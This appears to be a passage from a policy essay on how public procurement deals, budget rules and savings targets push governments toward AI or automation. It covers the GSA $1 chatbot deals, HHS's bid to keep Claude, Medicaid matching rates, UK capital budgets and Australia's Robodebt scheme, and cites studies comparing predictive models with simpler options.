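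Chaillan called the result a way around competition law through "exploitative loopholes", according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). Ask Sage had an obvious interest in the outcome, since it is hard to sell AI to an agency that can get ChatGPT for a dollar. But the dismissals leave a gap, because a $1 price hurts other AI suppliers most, and those that sell through the same reseller can't challenge it at GAO. A firm that lost business for its form-design service or ordinary software would probably have even less standing.

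### What a cheap trial is worth

GSA defends the deals by saying that agencies wanted to try AI before committing to a lengthy purchase. Its officials say they deliberately limited the first deals to a fixed period to make it easier for agencies to start. This is a good argument, because an agency learns more from a year of real work than from a sales demonstration, and if the tool disappoints, it has spent $1 rather than $4m.

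How much an agency learns depends on what it measures. If it gives all its staff access at once, it has no comparison group without the tool. It can count logins, but people may log in often to a tool that saves them little time, especially when using it costs their office nothing.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) designed a better trial in June 2026. It asked for pilots of up to 1,000 users each, with the option of expanding to 10,000, and planned to run several vendors' products in parallel before deciding on a larger contract. It also wanted a common unit of AI use to compare products that vendors bill for differently. HHS wrote that the pilots would produce evidence that paper research couldn't, according to Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026).

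These pilots should help HHS choose between AI vendors, but HHS won't learn much from them about whether a team needs AI, because every option being compared is an advanced AI model. Adding a few offices that spend the same money on better templates or an extra member of staff would let HHS find out, and would probably cost little compared with the contract that follows.

Another reply to the critics is that vendors have competed with each other. An agency could have bought ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for a total of $2.89. Staff who have used two or three chatbots are less dependent on any one of them, and vendors knew that agencies had alternatives when they set renewal prices. OpenAI's discount is larger than Anthropic's, but their list prices differ, so the percentages don't show which is cheaper for a given job.

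The new pricing may protect an agency's choice more than it appears to. Under the flat $1 price, extra requests cost the agency nothing, so it had no financial reason to consider whether a search box or a saved template would do. Now that agencies pay by the token, each use adds to the bill. There is also no minimum spend, so an agency that stops using the tool stops paying. AI and other options therefore compete on more even terms than in the first year, although the comparison still leaves out half of AI's price.

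The drawback is that usage bills are hard to predict. The analyst firm Gartner blames this partly on vendors being unclear about how they count and charge for tokens, FedScoop reports. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, points out that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost. An agency may therefore sign up without a reliable budget and learn what its usage costs from the first few invoices.

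### The health department's request to keep Claude

HHS was the first agency to take OpenAI's $1 offer. In December 2025 it also gave its whole workforce Claude, so that everyone had "two secure cutting-edge AI capabilities", FedScoop's Madison Alder reported. Ten months later, with Anthropic's promotional price due to end on 31 October, HHS published a notice that it intended to give Anthropic a contract without competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) describes what the department wanted and how it justified the request.

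HHS asked for a limited award to keep its existing service going until it could hold a competition. It listed needs such as chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis, and argued that only Claude could meet them. Its reasons were that Claude belongs to Anthropic and that the requirement was "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", wording that excluded every other product.

Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice seemed to be an admission of dependence. She said the services sounded like fairly general chatbot functions, and that avoiding the trouble of switching is "not a normal justification" for skipping competition. If changing vendors had become too difficult or expensive, she said, HHS had negotiated badly despite plenty of warnings.

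The claim that only Claude would do is harder to accept given the department's history. In March 2026 it had switched Claude off after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Officials told staff to move their work to the department's other approved AI tools, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. GSA restored Anthropic's products to its purchasing system on 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. HHS staff had therefore probably managed without Claude for at least about a month.

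The switch-off may still have set work back. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, said it would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. Counting back from March 2026, those efforts began around September 2024, nearly a year before the $1 deals. Much of the dependence must therefore have come from earlier work under ordinary terms, so the promotional price can't explain all of it.

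There is also a reasonable case for a short bridging contract. If HHS moved thousands of people off Claude in November and Claude then won the competition in the spring, the department would have paid for two moves and gained nothing. But HHS had known since it took the offer that the price was temporary, so it could have held the competition during the discount period, while it could still credibly threaten to switch.

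HHS plans to buy its long-term AI services through a blanket purchase agreement, which fixes terms with several suppliers in advance and lets the department order from any of them. When the notice appeared, it wasn't clear whether the competition for that agreement had started. A week later, GSA's 40% discount let agencies keep buying Claude with no minimum order, which weakened the argument that HHS needed a special award to avoid an interruption.

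### Tied to one vendor, or to AI

The HHS case involves two kinds of commitment that are easy to confuse. Being locked in to a vendor means it is expensive to move from, say, Claude to Gemini, while being committed to AI means it is expensive to go back to working without a model. An agency can easily be committed to AI without being locked in to a vendor.

HHS's experience in March suggests that switching between general chatbots is feasible, if unpleasant. The department could order the change in a day because staff already had other approved tools. Systems built around a particular model are harder to move. The FDA's own chatbot, Elsa, had been using Claude, and the agency had to start moving it to Gemini. Officials did not propose in either case that staff go back to working without AI.

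This difference affects the letter-writing agency's costs. Suppose that after the first year, a rival AI company offers to do the job for $160,000 a year, and switching costs $20,000. The agency would pay $340,000 over the next two years instead of $360,000, saving $20,000. Keeping the editor from the start would have been cheapest, but going back would still cost $390,000 over those two years.

Most of the safeguards under discussion deal with vendors. GSA has drafted a contract clause for AI purchases that would, among other things, guarantee that agencies can take their work to another supplier, according to Lawfare. HHS's planned agreement would keep several AI companies competing for its orders. Both would be useful, but they could also make an agency more comfortable committing to AI, since it would have less reason to fear being stuck with one company. Protecting the non-AI option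 takes different measures, such as keeping the editor's post open during a trial or requiring a business case before an agency builds a process that can't run without a model.

Low prices aren't the only reason agencies made this commitment. In his AI Action Plan, the president told agencies to ensure that all employees whose work could benefit from the most advanced models had access to them. HHS cites that instruction in its AI strategy as its reason for making ChatGPT available to everyone. It might well have bought some licences at full price, but covering the whole department at that price would have been a much bigger decision. The instruction and a $1 offer came within weeks of each other, so we can't separate their effects by looking at when agencies adopted AI.

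The new prices could help separate them. The instruction still applies, but agencies now have to pay for what they use. If spending on ChatGPT and Claude in 2027 is low across most agencies, then much of the first year's adoption depended on the tools being almost free. High spending would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect the difficulty of switching as well as the tools' usefulness. Comparing agencies that ordered in 2025 with similar ones that waited would help, particularly if those that waited, which saw the real price first, chose AI for fewer kinds of work.

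## Do budget rules and savings targets favour automation?

Ordinary budget rules get less attention than grants and one-dollar offers, which are publicly announced, but they apply every year and to far more money. They can make software cheaper for an agency than staff, or make money for new projects easier to get than money for day-to-day operations. A government can also write a saving into its budget before anyone has built the system meant to produce it. Most of these rules are older than the current wave of AI and few mention it, so they may favour automation in general, or just spending cuts, without favouring AI in particular.

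### What a dollar of Medicaid administration costs a state

US states run Medicaid, and the federal government pays part of their administrative costs, normally half. In 1972 Congress authorised higher rates for computer systems that process claims and retrieve information. MACPAC's *State Medicaid Enterprise Systems* (2026), a brief by the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, describes the current rates, which substantially reduce what a state pays for these systems.

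| What the state buys | Federal share | State's cost per dollar | What $1m of state money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building an approved system | 90% | 10 cents | $10m |
| Operating an approved system | 75% | 25 cents | $4m |
| Most other administration | 50% | 50 cents | $2m |

States keep this money, whereas agencies now generally have to repay the Technology Modernization Fund in full.

Suppose a state has too few people to answer calls from patients choosing a health plan. It could hire more call handlers for $5m over five years, or build an automated assistant for $4m and run it for $1m a year, a five-year total of $9m. The federal government pays half the cost of the call handlers, so they cost the state $2.5m. If the assistant qualifies for the higher federal rates of 90% for building and 75% for running, it costs the state $0.4m to build and $1.25m to run, or $1.65m in all. The state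 saves $0.85m by choosing the assistant, but taxpayers as a whole pay $4m more. The state would have a financial reason to hire the call handlers only if their total cost were below $3.3m.

The gap is much smaller for staff who decide whether people qualify for Medicaid. CMS's *Mechanized Claims Processing and Information Retrieval Systems* (2016), a letter to state Medicaid directors, sets the federal share at 75% for most of this work, including taking in applications, resolving inconsistencies in the data, making the decision and updating a case when someone moves house or changes jobs. The rate also covers supervisors and support staff. If the call handlers in the example did this kind of work, they would cost the state $1.25m instead of $2.5m, so the state would hire them.

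Closely related tasks can qualify for different rates. The 75% rate applies to calls about applications, but calls about benefits or choice of plan qualify for only 50%, so the state has to divide up its call handlers' time. The state can also claim 75% for producing an eligibility letter but only 50% for posting it. The 75% rate for ongoing casework excludes checks that staff make after someone has enrolled. Software for those checks could qualify for 90% of its building cost, so the rates still strongly favour automation for this work.

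Eligibility staff seem to qualify for the higher federal match rate only because they work with an approved system. MACPAC's *Federal match rates for Medicaid administrative activities* lists general eligibility work at 50% and the operation of an approved eligibility system at 75%, and CMS treats caseworkers as part of operating the system. A state that buys the system may therefore also reduce what it pays for its existing staff. A state that spends $100m a year on caseworkers would save $25m a year if all of them moved from 50% to 75%, which could easily matter more than the discount on the software. States spent $7.4bn on eligibility staff in 2025, at a mixture of the two rates.

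Congress subsidises more than technology in this way. The federal government also pays 75% of the cost of skilled medical staff who help administer the programme and of interpreters for children whose families don't mainly speak English. It pays 90% of the cost of administering family planning services. A state that needs more nurses to review treatment requests pays the same share of their cost as it does for operating software, though it pays a smaller share for building software.

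### Do the rates change what states buy?

States spent $9.0bn on Medicaid systems in 2025, about a fifth of all their Medicaid administrative spending. Roughly a third went on building the systems and most of the rest on running them. At the published federal matching rates, states pay only about a fifth of the $9.0bn themselves.

Some of the history suggests that the rates matter. In 2011 CMS extended the higher rates to eligibility systems. Spending on systems then rose as a share of administrative spending from 2012 to 2015, and after that it grew at about the same rate as other administrative spending. MACPAC attributes some of the growth to the 2011 rule. But the rule was meant to support the Affordable Care Act, which changed who could get Medicaid and how they applied, so states would have needed new systems whatever the rate.

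The differences between states suggest that the federal rates are far from decisive. Tennessee, Texas and California all faced the same rates, but in 2025 Tennessee spent 60% of its administrative budget on systems, Texas 27% and California 7%. Some of this variation may reflect how states classify their costs or when they were replacing old systems, but the figures would probably be more similar if the rates left states little choice.

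CMS pays most of the bill, so it also has a strong reason to stop states from overspending. A state must submit a plan before it can claim the higher rates, and the plan often includes a cost-benefit analysis and an analysis of alternatives. For commercial software, CMS asks in its letter for a comparison that covers long-term running costs and any lock-in. The state must show that its choice is the most economical for the Medicaid programme, including the federal share. A reviewer who applied this test properly would reject the $9m assistant in favour of the $5m call handlers.

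Reviewers may not make that comparison. The letter is mostly about choosing between kinds of software, so a state could compare three products without pricing the extra staff. A plan also counts as approved if CMS doesn't respond within 60 days.

The rates don't favour AI over older software. An AI tool gets 90% of its building cost if CMS approves it, and so does a plain claims database. Subscriptions, which vendors now use to sell a lot of AI, also qualify. The rate is 90% for the first licence and 75% for later ones, so a tool with a constant price of $1m a year costs the state $100,000 at first and $250,000 a year afterwards.

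A 2025 budget law gives states another reason to automate by requiring them to check whether people on Medicaid meet new work and community engagement requirements or are exempt. States must use reliable information they already hold, such as payroll data, and can ask the person for documents only if they can't use that information. Software is the practical way to match millions of people against payroll records, and MACPAC expects spending on systems to rise as a result. The 90% rate makes this matching cheap for states. Ordinary matching software would often be enough to comply, so the rule favours automation rather than AI.

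### Capital and day-to-day budgets in the UK

The UK Treasury gives departments separate budgets for capital spending, such as buildings and new systems, and for day-to-day costs, such as pay and subscriptions. If one budget is easier to increase than the other, the effect can be similar to that of different matching rates, which the Treasury doesn't offer.

Departments told the National Audit Office that it was easier to bid for capital than for day-to-day funding (*Digital transformation in government*, 2024). As a result, some built services and then struggled to maintain them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), which drew on a survey of more than 500 leaders in 120 public bodies, reached a similar conclusion. Only 43–46% of the digital spending it examined from the 2020 and 2021 spending reviews was for day-to-day costs,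 compared with a benchmark of 78% elsewhere in the public sector.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the UK figure covers new spending, and new projects need more money upfront than an established IT department does. The data also cover at most 40% of the total. Still, only one in five people surveyed thought the funding model let them invest in digital services and run them effectively.

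The split between capital and running-cost budgets can decide a purchase. A hypothetical department could build its own case system for £2m and run it for £0.4m a year, or subscribe to one for £0.8m a year. Over five years, each option costs £4m. If the department has plenty of capital but only £0.5m a year to spare for running costs, it can afford to build but not to subscribe. It also can't afford to spend £0.6m a year on extra caseworkers, even though they would cost £3m over five years, £1m less than either system.

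The budget split also affects who does the work. Departments can treat fees to outside suppliers as capital more easily than they can get money for permanent staff, and limits on headcount push them the same way. The average digital contractor in the public sector costs £182,000 a year, compared with £61,000 for a permanent employee. A manager could hire nearly three employees for the price of one contractor and still have to choose the contractor. (The Medicaid rates don't have this flaw, because the federal government pays 90% for state employees who work on building a system too. States nevertheless spend 82% of their systems money on contractors, so budget rules can't be the only cause.)

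### New programmes before maintenance

Maintenance usually comes out of the day-to-day budget, so it is often postponed or cut. More than a quarter of the riskiest old systems in UK government have no funding for repairs, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The agency that licenses drivers and vehicles put off fixing one of these systems because it had to spend the money on implementing an urgent change in the law. A senior NHS leader said that priorities were revised at least once a year, and that the cuts always fell on "the 'fix the stack' work rather than the work the ministers want".

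The National Audit Office found that a programme to modernise the tax authority's technology also fell short, partly because of unforeseen technical problems and partly because some of the money went elsewhere, as reported in The Stack's *HMRC's CDIO under pressure to innovate and find more savings* (2025).

The UK government's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) helps explain why this keeps happening. Business cases don't always include the cost of running a service, and when they do, departments often treat that money as a quick saving they can make during the year. Cutting maintenance does little visible harm for a while, so it is easier than cancelling a new programme, which would disappoint a minister immediately.

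The Treasury and the Government Digital Service now monitor departments to make sure they don't divert money meant for cybersecurity and old systems, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). This form of earmarking protects less exciting work, so earmarked money doesn't always favour new technology.

It is less clear whether the UK's budget split favours AI. An AI system that contractors build for a department can count as capital. But a chatbot subscription counts as day-to-day spending, so the preference for capital works against it, as it does against hiring clerks. The UK government found that some departments had got digital projects approved assuming the costs were capital, then struggled to move the money when the costs turned out to be for subscriptions. As more AI is sold as a service, the preference for capital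 may increasingly hold back its adoption.

The demand for evidence can hold AI back too. The Treasury wants projects to show clear costs and benefits, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that only 8% of the government's AI projects showed measurable benefits and 16% showed forecast costs. Digital leaders complain that they have to predict too much too early, which is especially hard for something new. A finance director might reply that a project without a cost forecast shouldn't get money yet.

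The UK's rules mostly favour anything a department can present as a new project with an end date. This includes some AI, a lot of ordinary software, and contractors, but not repairs, subscriptions or permanent staff. Shortening a form, for example, would take little besides staff time, which departments find hardest to fund.

Officials also have a reason to promise too much under these rules. A programme needs an early business case to get money, and digital leaders told the National Audit Office that they felt an incentive to show a high return, so they forecast further ahead than they reliably could. The result is usually a disappointing project, but it can be much worse when the government puts the forecast into its budget.

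### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government set out to recover welfare overpayments through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It ran until November 2019, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how it came about. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the commission's overview, which traces the scheme back to the budget.

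The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had for years compared the earnings people reported to it with those their employers reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, staff looked at the cases most likely to involve an overpayment, about 20,000 a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

The department proposed to go much further. It had found 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years and forecast that pursuing them would bring in A$1.1bn, or nearly A$1,300 per case. In May 2015 the government put the measure into its budget in a package meant to save A$1.7bn over five years, mostly from this scheme.

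At 20,000 cases a year, staff would have needed 43 years to get through them all. The forecast saving therefore depended on removing most of the staff from the process, a change the commission called critical. The government could in principle have hired thousands of extra compliance officers, but their pay would have reduced the saving, so once the figure was in the budget, automation was in practice the only way to reach it.

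The forecast also seems to have assumed that the unexamined cases were worth as much as the examined ones. Staff had picked the strongest cases every year, and the commission thought they had probably already recovered most of the overpayments by value. The hundreds of thousands of remaining cases were therefore likely to be worth much less. The old process may well have been an adequate non-AI option for recovering real debts, but it couldn't produce the saving in the budget because much of that money was never owed.

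### How the debts arose

The new system asked people to go online and explain any difference between the two sets of figures. If they didn't reply, or if they agreed with the employer's total, it spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often a full year. It then compared the result with the benefits those people had received each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her A$13,000 in earnings, spread over 26 fortnights, averages A$500 a fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If her benefit would have fallen by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$150, the system would calculate that she had been overpaid A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights and bill her A$2,275, although she owed nothing.

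Robodebt applied a fixed rule that anyone could follow with a calculator. It involved no machine learning, so it isn't evidence that AI makes bad decisions. The rule would have been just as wrong if staff had applied it, and the department did use it with manual processing in 2015. Automation changed the scale. In September 2016 the department went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, which equalled the number of cases staff had previously reviewed in a year.

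Some design choices make sense only as ways to protect the saving. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told compliance officers to send people back to the website. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

### Why nobody stopped it

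The government had several chances to find out that the scheme wouldn't work. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because benefits depend on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. The proposal ministers saw in February 2015 said the law would need to change. By early March, a new version said no change was needed and didn't mention averaging.

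The 2015 trials were another warning, because only about 40% of people contacted the department. It could therefore expect to raise debts against most of the rest by averaging. The department launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual version.

A pilot is useful only if a bad result can change the plan. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the start of the pilot to April 2015, a month before the government put the scheme's savings in its budget. If officials had stopped the scheme after that, the government would have had to find over a billion dollars elsewhere or admit to a larger deficit. This probably made the pilot's results easier to ignore, although the budget wasn't the only pressure. The government had also promised to be tough on welfare fraud. By early 2017, when newspapers filled with stories of false debts,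 it had twice extended the scheme to further years, in late 2015 and in 2016–17. Instead of pausing the scheme, ministers attacked the people who complained.

The scheme's planned savings eventually reached A$4.7bn, but it saved only A$406m and cost A$971m, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The amount saved was less than 9% of the plan. The commission put the net cost at about A$565m, a figure the minister responsible read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750m from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The commission heard from victims about their fear when the notices and debt collectors arrived, and it heard of people who had killed themselves.

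The cost of Robodebt has kept growing. A class action ended in a 2020 settlement, which AAP put at A$1.2bn and iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* put at A$1.8bn. They may have counted refunds and cancelled debts differently. Only about A$112m of it was paid out as settlement payments in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, with A$475m in compensation, A$13.5m for legal costs and up to A$60m for administration.

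AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4bn. If that figure includes refunded and cancelled debts, it overstates what the scheme cost taxpayers, because refunding money people never owed only reverses the original mistake. The compensation, legal fees and running costs are real losses.

Many of the commission's 57 recommendations concern how the government treats people on benefits and how its lawyers work. Two deal directly with automated decisions, and six deal with how proposals get into the budget. Two of those six would require officials to document the assumptions behind a forecast saving and give them to the finance department to test. This emphasis fits the evidence well, because better software would have had fewer technical faults but still could not have produced A$4.7bn in savings that did not exist.

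The budget target primarily favoured cuts, and it favoured automation as a way to make them. A government with the same target today might well use AI, since vendors can promise to replace even more staff time. This could help or harm the people affected. A model that reads payslips could make it affordable to check what someone earned each fortnight, which was the step Robodebt skipped. A model could also send out unfounded demands that are better written. Much would depend on whether the forecast saving left any money for checking.

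### Paying for results

Governments can avoid some of these problems by paying for what an agency achieves instead of what it buys. If an agency gets the same money for faster decisions whether it uses software or staff, the funding gives it no reason to prefer software.

CMS used to judge a new Medicaid IT system by whether it arrived on time, on budget and with the promised functions. It now also wants evidence that the system achieves certain outcomes. An eligibility system, for example, has to let the state decide applications within 90 days. CMS certifies a system only after at least six months of use, and can withdraw the higher rate of federal funding if the system stops meeting the requirements. States can add their own goals, but MACPAC notes that CMS hasn't made clear whether states would lose funding for missing them.

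This should discourage states from buying systems that don't work, but it still favours software over other options because the reward is a discount on technology. A state that cuts its decision time to 90 days by simplifying the form and hiring caseworkers achieves the outcome CMS wanted, but doesn't get 90% of the cost back because it didn't spend the money on technology.

The UK government has recommended testing staged funding for innovative technologies, with AI as its example. A team would get a small amount of money first and more once it showed progress, instead of having to forecast all the costs and benefits at the start. Estonia has released digital funding in stages since 2022, and New South Wales has linked smaller payments to progress toward specific outcomes.

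Staged funding directly addresses the temptation to forecast high returns. Robodebt's 2015 trials might have mattered more if the rest of the money and the forecast savings had depended on them. But staged funding could make it easier for an AI project to get its first payment if the AI team can begin without a full business case while a team that wants to redesign a paper process has to write one. Offering staged funding to both teams would remove that advantage.

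Departments also need to agree on what counts as progress, but the review found that most business cases for digital projects had no agreed outcome measures. Without these, a team could get its next payment just by showing that it had built a prototype or signed up users.

Measuring the wrong result can be worse than measuring none. If the Australian government had hired a company to run Robodebt and paid it 10% of whatever it recovered, the company would have earned A$75m from the A$750m that the government had no right to collect. Since each extra letter cost almost nothing, the company would have had a reason to automate but no financial reason to answer the phone. If the contract had instead paid 10% of the money that people still owed after a fair chance to appeal, minus the cost of handling mistakes, the company would probably have wanted to keep some of the compliance officers.

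## How often would an option without AI have been good enough?

No study appears to have sampled public AI projects and checked how many had an adequate non-AI option, so nobody knows the overall rate. A few studies have compared AI with an alternative in a particular service, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of work. Wisconsin schools could probably have chosen which students to help about as well without individual AI scores, and German employment offices might gain more from extra interviews than from a better model. But AI did much better than the existing method at identifying police officers at risk of serious incidents, and it seems to be good at summarising long reports.

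### Who has to compare

US federal agencies have had to justify some of their AI since 2024. Under OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an agency had to write an impact assessment for any AI that affected people's rights or safety. The agency had to state the expected benefit and, where it could, quantify it, for example as shorter waits or lower costs. If it couldn't, it was supposed to show that AI was "better suited to accomplish the relevant task as compared to alternative strategies".

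An agency that could measure a benefit from AI did not explicitly have to show that an option without AI would have been worse. For example, a benefits office that expected AI to cut waits from 60 days to 40 could report the 20-day saving without checking whether a shorter form would have saved 25.

The following year, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced that memo. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must now assess the benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" and summarise the direct costs and any expected savings. This improves on the earlier memo by covering measurable benefits too, but it compares AI with what the agency does today, not with the best alternative. In the claims-backlog example,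 AI triage would pass because it is £0.3m better than current practice, and the agency would not have to mention the form and clerks, which are worth £0.6m.

Many purchases fall outside the rule. For example, a chatbot that drafts routine letters usually isn't high-impact. OMB also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, so an agency can spend its pilot money before comparing AI with other options. Federal grants are exempt too, although in 2024 OMB encouraged agencies to consider its safeguards when setting grant criteria.

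UK guidance addresses the better question of whether AI is the right tool for a job, but with less force. *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), introduces a guide for civil servants that includes advice on this question. The UK Government's *AI Playbook Posters* tell staff to select the most appropriate technology and, in the next line, to be open to AI. A fuller version of this principle adds that staff should always consider whether something simpler would solve the problem more easily.

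The Scottish Government's *Decide whether AI is the right solution* gives the most direct guidance. It tells teams to start from the problem and ask whether a simpler solution could achieve the same outcome, and it adds that not using AI can be the right decision. A team that took this seriously would consider changes such as shortening a form, but a team that already has money for AI has little reason to consider them. British officials have a stronger duty to compare options when they prepare a business case, but they often neglect that stage.

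There is little sign that public bodies make these comparisons routinely. Employment offices in many countries test or use algorithms that predict who will stay out of work, but *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) says that systematic assessments of these tools against other ways of helping jobseekers "remain absent". None of the 40 Danish projects described earlier included a planned comparison either. US agencies may make such comparisons more often in their impact assessments, but outsiders can't easily tell, because OMB requires agencies to publish summaries of their waivers but only to be ready to show it how they carried out the assessments.

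### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted which middle-school students would fail to finish high school on time, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system applied machine learning to more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, race, family income and the make-up of the school. It labelled about 11% of students as high risk so that schools could look at them first. By 2015, 52% of respondents to a federal survey had such a system.

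Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the system's scores for about 215,000 students with whether they graduated on time. The system sorted students well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. Given one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, it ranked the two correctly about 80% of the time.

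Identifying high-risk students accurately helps them only if the school then does something useful for them. To measure whether the high-risk label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. The two groups were nearly identical, except that the labelled students had priority for help. The label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

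One possible reason is that the state told schools which students to look at first but not how to help them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* also reports that nobody systematically collected data on what schools did. Warning systems elsewhere had similarly weak results. In a randomised trial with 73 schools, they slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions.

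Perdomo and colleagues then considered a simpler method that uses only facts about students' schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income. Adding data on individual students made predictions slightly more accurate, but they argue that the extra accuracy doesn't matter for deciding whom to help. Tutoring is wasted mainly on students who would have graduated anyway, so a good method only has to avoid picking too many of them. In Wisconsin, where rich and poor families mostly live in different districts, choosing whole schools does this about as well as choosing individual students. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

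The argument holds for any effect of tutoring within the estimated range, and even if individual scores were highly accurate. Perdomo also told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools or districts would offer a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". A state that knows a school is struggling can send it two more counsellors, whereas a school given a list of students' names has to find the counsellors itself.

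The individual scores also had a flaw that statewide accuracy figures would not show. Among students whose real chance of graduating on time was about 80%, the system gave White students a score of around 35% and non-White students a score closer to 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although a main aim of the system was to help students from disadvantaged groups.

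This is the clearest published case of an adequate non-AI option, but nobody has tried the school-based method, so the comparison relies on past data. The comparison also assumes that help works about equally well for any student who isn't very likely to graduate. That is plausible for general tutoring but less so for a scheme aimed at students who have just stopped coming to class, though an attendance register would identify most of them. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the result to places very different from Wisconsin, such as New York City.

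### More interviews or a better model

An employment office that wants to help people at risk of long unemployment can find them by improving its predictions or by paying caseworkers to interview more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues worked out which would find more at-risk people, using records on 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a machine learning model on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on those who lost theirs in 2015. It explained about 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is normal for predictions about people's lives.

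About 15% of unemployment spells in the data lasted more than a year. If the office interviewed the tenth of jobseekers that the model ranked as most at risk, it would find 28% of the long-term unemployed. If it interviewed a quarter, it would find 56%. To find at least 75%, it would have to interview about 40% of jobseekers.

Suppose an office has 1,000 new jobseekers, 150 of whom will be out of work for more than a year, and each interview costs €50 (an invented price).

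| Interviews | Found with the model | Found by picking at random | Cost per extra person found with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 15 | about €120 |
| 250 | 84 | 38 | about €180 |
| 400 | about 113 | 60 | about €260 |

The first row favors AI, because the office finds 27 more people with the same 100 interviews than it would by chance. The gap overstates what the model adds in practice, since caseworkers who know something about a person would also do better than chance. Still, an office with no sensible way of choosing whom to interview should probably adopt one before hiring anyone.

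Once an employment office has a basic model, it can find more people by doing more interviews or by improving the model. Going from 100 to 250 interviews costs €7,500 and doubles the number of people found, from 42 to 84. To find 84 people with only 100 interviews, the office would need a model that is right about 84 of the 100 people it picks. No employment office is likely to get a model that accurate, however much it spends.

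Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues turn this into a general test, the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = extra people found by adding interviews ÷ extra people found by improving the model

If the ratio is 2, adding interviews is better value unless it costs more than twice as much as improving the model. The ratio depends on the size of the improvements being compared. Here they were equal, such as interviewing another 10% of jobseekers and explaining another 10% of the variation. Better prediction is worth most when the office can predict almost nothing or when its predictions are nearly perfect. In between, where most real systems are, the ratio is usually above 1, and it becomes very large when the office can interview only a small share of the people who need help.

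Replacing the model with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that fits on one sheet of paper, lost between 1% and 8% of the value. With 100 interviews, that is at most three or four of the 42 people, and about a dozen extra interviews would find them. At €50 per interview, the complex model is therefore worth up to about €600 per 1,000 jobseekers. A small office would do better with the decision tree. A national service with a million new jobseekers a year might gain as much as €600,000 from the complex model, which could well cover the cost of running it.

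The tree strictly counts as AI, because a computer learned its questions from data. OMB's definition excludes no system for being too simple, but it does exclude rules that officials write themselves. In the German case, the options without AI are therefore to hold more interviews or to have caseworkers write a similar set of questions from experience. Nobody has tested the second option.

These calculations count how many people are found, but not how many of them got jobs. The gain from a better model is also hypothetical, because Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues calculated it by artificially shrinking the existing model's errors. A real office would also need to get the data first. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which also weighs prediction against capacity using German records, notes that researchers made the data set by linking several administrative sources and that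 agencies do not yet use it in their everyday work. Linking those sources would add to the cost of the AI option.

### Where AI clearly did better

US police departments use early intervention systems to spot officers who may be at risk of an adverse incident, so that supervisors can step in. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) describes an AI version developed at the University of Chicago. Compared with the existing system, it identified 10–20% more of the officers who went on to have an adverse incident within a year and raised 50–60% fewer false alarms.

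Suppose the old system correctly flagged 100 officers and wrongly flagged 400. The new one would correctly flag 110 to 120 and wrongly flag 160 to 200. Supervisors would have about 300 files to review instead of 500, and roughly two in five of the flagged officers would be at risk, up from one in five. Extra staff could have reviewed the old list faster, but they couldn't have found the at-risk officers missing from it.

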